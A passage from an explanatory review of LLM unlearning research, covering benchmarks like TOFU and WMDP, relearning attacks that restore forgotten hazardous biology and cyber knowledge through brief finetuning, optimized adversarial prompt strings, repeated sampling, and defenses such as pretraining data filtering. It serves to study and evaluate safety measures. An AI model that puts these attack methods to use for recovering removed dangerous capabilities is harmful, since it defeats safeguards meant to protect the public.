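They also recommend that benchmark designers hold back some questions, in formats that developers haven't seen, and say exactly which data a model is to unlearn. They favor tests in which the model learns the material during finetuning and then unlearns it, as in TOFU, because retraining the model without that material takes little enough compute to provide a true comparison. They recommend membership inference as a further check on whether the data still influences the model.

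Thaker and colleagues want methods with proofs as well as better tests. Some exist for smaller models, such as splitting the data into shards or building a structure on top of a fixed base model from which records are easy to delete. They acknowledge that these are "largely inapplicable" to large language models because of their size and running time. Differential privacy is another option, but covering many deleted records at once requires a stronger form of it that can badly hurt performance. They suggest measuring the mutual information between the deleted data and the unlearned model, which would show how much the model reveals about the data without requiring it to match a retrained one.

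The paper concludes that reliable solutions in "privacy-critical domains" will require formal guarantees. It doesn't extend this claim to weapons knowledge, and doing so would not be straightforward. A proof that certain papers no longer influence a model would satisfy a deletion request, but it wouldn't show whether the model could still help someone make a pathogen.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) took up part of this program in *OpenUnlearning*, which brought 13 unlearning methods and 16 evaluations together in one framework covering TOFU, WMDP and a third benchmark, MUSE. They also tested the metrics for faithfulness and robustness, using more than 450 released models. But *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses the old format, measuring forgetting by accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, and what the model retains by accuracy on MMLU.

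### The case for targeting capabilities

Some researchers would still use the word "unlearning" for dangerous topics. Li and colleagues chose to target a capability so that even a jailbroken model couldn't provide dangerous knowledge. They also expected the boundary problem, so WMDP concentrates on offensive knowledge, and unlearning it is meant to leave knowledge such as biosafety protocols intact. When the same facts are useful to both attackers and defenders, they propose that a company offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. This is a sensible answer to the Botox problem for a company that keeps its weights private and can vet applicants.

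Li and colleagues describe unlearning as one part of a larger solution that would include measures outside AI, such as screening all orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that a model with a low score on their benchmark probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The guardrail and ECO results undercut the first claim, since a low score can come from a filter or a stray word in a heading.

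Barez and colleagues, a team of 19 that includes researchers from Oxford and the UK's AI Safety Institute, also treat control of dangerous capabilities as a proper use of unlearning, but they are much less hopeful about it than Li and colleagues. They distinguish knowledge, which consists of particular facts or patterns, from capabilities, which come from combining many of them. A model that has unlearned a chemical synthesis may rebuild it from harmless chemistry it kept. They don't report an experiment that shows this, but the same reasoning limits exact unlearning.

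They raise a further drawback that neither WMDP nor MMLU would detect. A model may need to understand a danger to avoid it. If a developer removes detailed knowledge of security flaws, the model may stop recognizing those flaws in code it writes or reviews.

Barez and colleagues call privacy the "most viable application" of unlearning, because a deletion request names particular data. They are therefore close to Thaker and colleagues on what unlearning can deliver, and disagree mostly about what to call its other uses. They recommend that researchers look for specific cases where unlearning works for removing data, and develop other methods for controlling capabilities.

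## 2024 to 2026: unlearned knowledge that returns

The position paper tested unlearned models by changing the questions. In a relearning test, the tester instead trains the unlearned model a little further on harmless text that leaves out the forgotten material, then asks about that material again. If the model can answer correctly again, it probably still held something that the new text couldn't have taught it.

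In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Shengyuan Hu, Yiwei Fu, Steven Wu and Virginia Smith ran such tests on WMDP, TOFU and the Harry Potter books. They conclude that current methods "simply suppress the model outputs". They first posted the study in June 2024, three months after the guardrail paper. Thaker is not an author, but all four have written at least one unlearning paper with Thaker.

In their threat model, the adversary has more access than in the guardrail paper. The adversary can finetune the unlearned model, either because its weights are public or because a company sells finetuning through an API, but has neither the original model nor the whole forget set.

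### How one name brings back another

Most unlearning methods for language models work through the text one token at a time. For a forget-set text $x$ and a model with weights $w$, they optimize a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}_u(x, w) = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{i=2}^{|x|} \ell_u(x_i \mid x_{<i}, w),$$

where $\ell_u$ depends on the method. The aim is to make each token less likely given the tokens before it. Nothing in the loss targets the association between one part of the text and another, so a model that regains the start of a passage may continue it as before.

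Hu, Fu and colleagues tested this idea with lists of common first names. They finetuned Llama-2-7B until it could recite the lists, some of which had "Mark" directly after "Anthony". They made the model unlearn a set of male names until it never produced that pair, then trained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so the new text never included "Mark". The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the model produced the pair again.

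| Times the pair appeared in the original lists | After 7 training steps | After 12 steps | After 17 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 23 |
| 5 | 2 | 17 | 97 |
| 7 | 8 | 48 | 100 |

The new text couldn't have taught the model that "Mark" follows "Anthony". Recovery depended on how strongly the original training had linked the names, so the unlearned model must have kept the link.

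The team also tried further training on less relevant text. The pair came back 20% of the time after training on a list of women's names and 9% of the time after training on gibberish, compared with 0% after no further training. Part of the unlearning was apparently so shallow that almost any training disturbed it.

### Harry Potter and WMDP

In a more natural case, the team trained a Llama-2 chat model to memorize an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, made it unlearn the excerpt, and then trained it on general facts about the main characters. They gave the model the first half of each of 15 short passages and measured how closely its continuation matched the book, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.84 before unlearning, 0.19 after unlearning with gradient ascent, and 0.78 after the further training. The facts included no text from the excerpt, so the model can't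 have learned the sentences from them.

The team removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 rate the model's written answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.27 after unlearning with gradient ascent, and 6.2 after further training on benign text that contained no direct answers. With four other unlearning methods, the score after further training was between 4.97 and 6.14.

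This result is weaker evidence than the name experiment. An AI judge that rates answer quality may give a high score to a fluent answer that contains mistakes. The final score was slightly above the original model's, which could be noise or could mean that the training improved the answers in some other way. The largest model in the study had only 8 billion parameters.

The team could easily restore the RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not, to any great effect, its sentence completions, so RMU held up better than the other methods in that respect. They acknowledge that prompt filters and other guardrails could block the effect, because the relearned model receives the same questions as before. These guardrails would help only a company that keeps control of the service.

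### BLUR and the problem of fluency

In BLUR, the 2025 benchmark that Thaker co-authored, Hu and colleagues included relearning tests and extended the position paper's combined questions, which pair a forget-set question with a retain-set one, from TOFU to WMDP and two other benchmarks. One prompt, for example, combined a question about cloned viral DNA with one about Euler's theorem in number theory. They then measured how much of the original model's answer survived:

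$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the original model's answer}}.$$

The common subsequence consists of words that appear in both answers in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. On WMDP, the model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 0.23 on the ordinary questions alone and 0.06 when a hazardous question came with them. Scores fell by at least two-thirds for all five methods. Some of that drop may come from asking two things at once, which can't be ruled out because the main results don't include a matching score for the original model.

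For relearning, BLUR uses text at three levels of relevance: material closely related to the forgotten subject, general college biology, and Lorem Ipsum, the meaningless filler used in page layouts. None of it contains the answers. The scores below apply the same measure of recall to WMDP's hazardous questions.

| Method | After unlearning | Closely related text | College biology | Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
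| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Training on Lorem Ipsum raised every score, even though the text contains nothing about pathogens. Some of the rise probably came from the model regaining its fluency. Gradient ascent had badly garbled the model's output. Its answers to the hazardous questions had a perplexity of 229, compared with 1.5 for the original model's answers. Perplexity here measures how improbable a text is under the original model. Recall gives credit for words such as "the" and "of", so a model that goes back to writing normal sentences will score higher even if its answers are wrong.

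For gradient ascent, the gain from Lorem Ipsum was 18% of the gain from closely related text. The share was 37% for NPO and 42% for SCRUB. These shares are only a rough guide to the effect of fluency. They may be too low, because Lorem Ipsum isn't English prose, or too high, because even gibberish brought back some of the name pairs.

BLUR's Harry Potter results mostly fit this explanation. Gradient ascent left the model nearly as fluent as before, and Lorem Ipsum didn't noticeably change its score. SCRUB damaged fluency more, and Lorem Ipsum raised that model's score from 0.18 to 0.30. But fluency can't explain everything, because closely related text raised the gradient ascent model's score from 0.29 to 0.49 even though that model had little fluency to recover.

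BLUR's finding that more relevant text works better is less secure. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that the three texts differ in length, so one pass through each gives the model different amounts of training. When they used the same number of training steps for each text and took each run's best score, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. On Harry Potter, even Lorem Ipsum did about as well, which makes it harder to attribute the gains from Lorem Ipsum to fluency alone.

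Yoon and colleagues argue that sentence structure matters more than topic in relearning. On TOFU, they made a model forget the names of invented authors and counted only exact full names as recovered. Relearning on questions with the same wording about different authors brought names back in cases where relearning on other questions about the forgotten authors did not. A model is unlikely to produce an exact invented name through fluency alone, so this is better evidence of retained knowledge than a recall score. Rephrasing the forget-set questions in varied ways before unlearning made relearning less effective, which suggests a defense.

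### The objection that the test teaches the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a test that trains a model may add the knowledge it then detects. They finetuned Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy on questions about other invented authors rose too. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU, so its original training couldn't have covered any of these authors, and the improvement must have come from patterns in the questions.

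WMDP also has such patterns. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, well above chance. An unlearned model could therefore gain about 20 points in further training by learning to pick the longest answer, without learning any biology.

Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about attacks that optimize a string of text to place before each question. One earlier attack used 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 and reached nearly 55% accuracy on WMDP biology. Such a string can carry about

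$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits},$$

while specifying the right option for 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions takes about

$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

In principle, then, the string could hold the answers. But that is only an upper limit on what it contains, and the attackers optimized it on fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how the answers to all the others would have got in. The string could, however, have encoded a general habit, such as preferring long answers.

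Scores also depend on the answer format. Given an optimized string of this kind, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. After finetuning, scores based on letters returned to about the original level, but scores based on the answers' text often didn't, particularly for models unlearned with NPO.

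This objection weakens the RMU result in the relearning study, where only the multiple-choice answers returned. The complaint about format doesn't apply to the judged WMDP scores, since the model wrote its own answers, but the benign text may have taught it background knowledge that raised those scores. Ruling that out would require giving the same training to a model that had never learned the hazardous material. The objection applies much less to the name and Harry Potter experiments, because the missing words weren't in the new text.

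Feng and colleagues say current tests can overstate the success of unlearning as well as understate it, and they do not conclude that unlearning works. They recommend that researchers limit and report how much information a test could add to the model, and publish results for several answer formats.

### Repeated questions and agents

Some later tests leave the weights alone. Benchmarks usually record the model's single most likely answer, but deployed chatbots choose words partly at random, so a user who asks again may get a different reply. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the most revealing of $k$ replies to the same question:

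$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right],$$

where $S_j$ scores how far reply $j$ matches the forgotten answer, from 0 to 1. On TOFU, a model unlearned with NPO scored 0.21 with one reply and 0.75 with 128.

Most of that increase comes from guessing. The score of a model retrained without the forgotten authors rose from 0.17 to 0.62, because 128 guesses at a novelist's usual subject will often include the right one. Only the gap between 0.75 and 0.62 suggests that NPO left knowledge behind. The method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose scored 0.04 with 128 replies, well below the retrained model.

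On WMDP, they found that RMU leaked more as they sampled more replies, but only when the sampling was highly random. They had no retrained model for comparison. Multiple-choice scores are especially hard to interpret under repeated sampling, because random guessing gets a four-option question right at least once in eight tries about 90% of the time. Written answers graded by an AI judge showed the same trend for RMU, which is somewhat better evidence.

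An AI agent, which searches for information and uses tools, has more places where unlearned material can reappear. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked an agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results, retrieved text and summaries as well as its final answer. None of the twenty published methods they tested demonstrably removed a secret stored in the weights. The secrets were personal details such as dates of birth, so the result may not carry over to a broad subject like virology.

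### Making knowledge harder to restore

Several groups have tried to build unlearning that survives further training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes one such method. It cites an evaluation in which leading methods had recovery rates above 88%, and describes the underlying cause as still poorly understood.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to block the training signal. Finetuning adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which indicates how a small change in that weight would affect the model's errors. Some units in a network barely respond to small changes when their input is very negative. The method trains a temporary copy of the model on the forbidden subject to find the units the copy uses for it, then pushes those units in the real model into the unresponsive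 range.

After an attacker's finetuning, the protected Zephyr-7B scored 34.1% on WMDP biology, against 65.4% for the undefended model. But a model treated with RMU, an existing method, scored 34.8% in the same test, only 0.7 points higher. The attack also lasted only 150 training steps. In a TOFU test on a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, the attacker extracted about as much with the defense as without it.

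### Filtering before training

A developer can also keep hazardous text out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They used a keyword list to flag suspect documents. In one version of the pipeline, a classifier then checked the flagged documents in the data for the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

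The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of finetuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid a method that disrupts internal activations, but it had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

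These models also provide the comparison that Thaker and colleagues found missing for large language models, between a model trained with the hazardous documents and one trained without them. They offer some evidence on whether a model can rebuild dangerous knowledge from the ordinary biology it keeps. On a version of the test that scored each answer separately, without showing the list of options, the filtered models did no better than chance. But even the unfiltered model reached only about 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, and a more capable model might infer more.

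In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with repeated unlearning steps during training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make a model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does. At about 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens against filtering alone, 0.15 million against filtering followed by RMU, and 2.09 million against filtering with repeated unlearning. The advantage of this last method over filtering alone grew with model size, from 3 times as many tokens in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest.

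Still, 2 million tokens is about 0.01% of that model's training data. Filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens here but withstood 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. However, the two studies measured different things. A model may get better at predicting medical prose partly by picking up its style, whereas WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts.

Filtering also removes harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed over 8% of the documents. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), their classifier had a precision of 44% when set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so it removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* explores confining knowledge of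 a subject to particular weights during training so that developers can delete those weights afterward.

Most leading AI companies already do some filtering of training data, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering the safeguard of choice for models trained on biological sequences. Evo 2's training data, for example, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

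A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models answered questions well when the relevant passage was in the prompt, as it might be for an agent with a search tool. Adding a defense after training reduced this ability, but none of their defenses withstood finetuning combined with supplied text.

They also concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting the data, because even WMDP's fairly harmless collection of papers was expensive to build. An attacker would need more dangerous material and the expertise to recognize it. Nobody has yet measured how much of that work it would take to undo the filtering.
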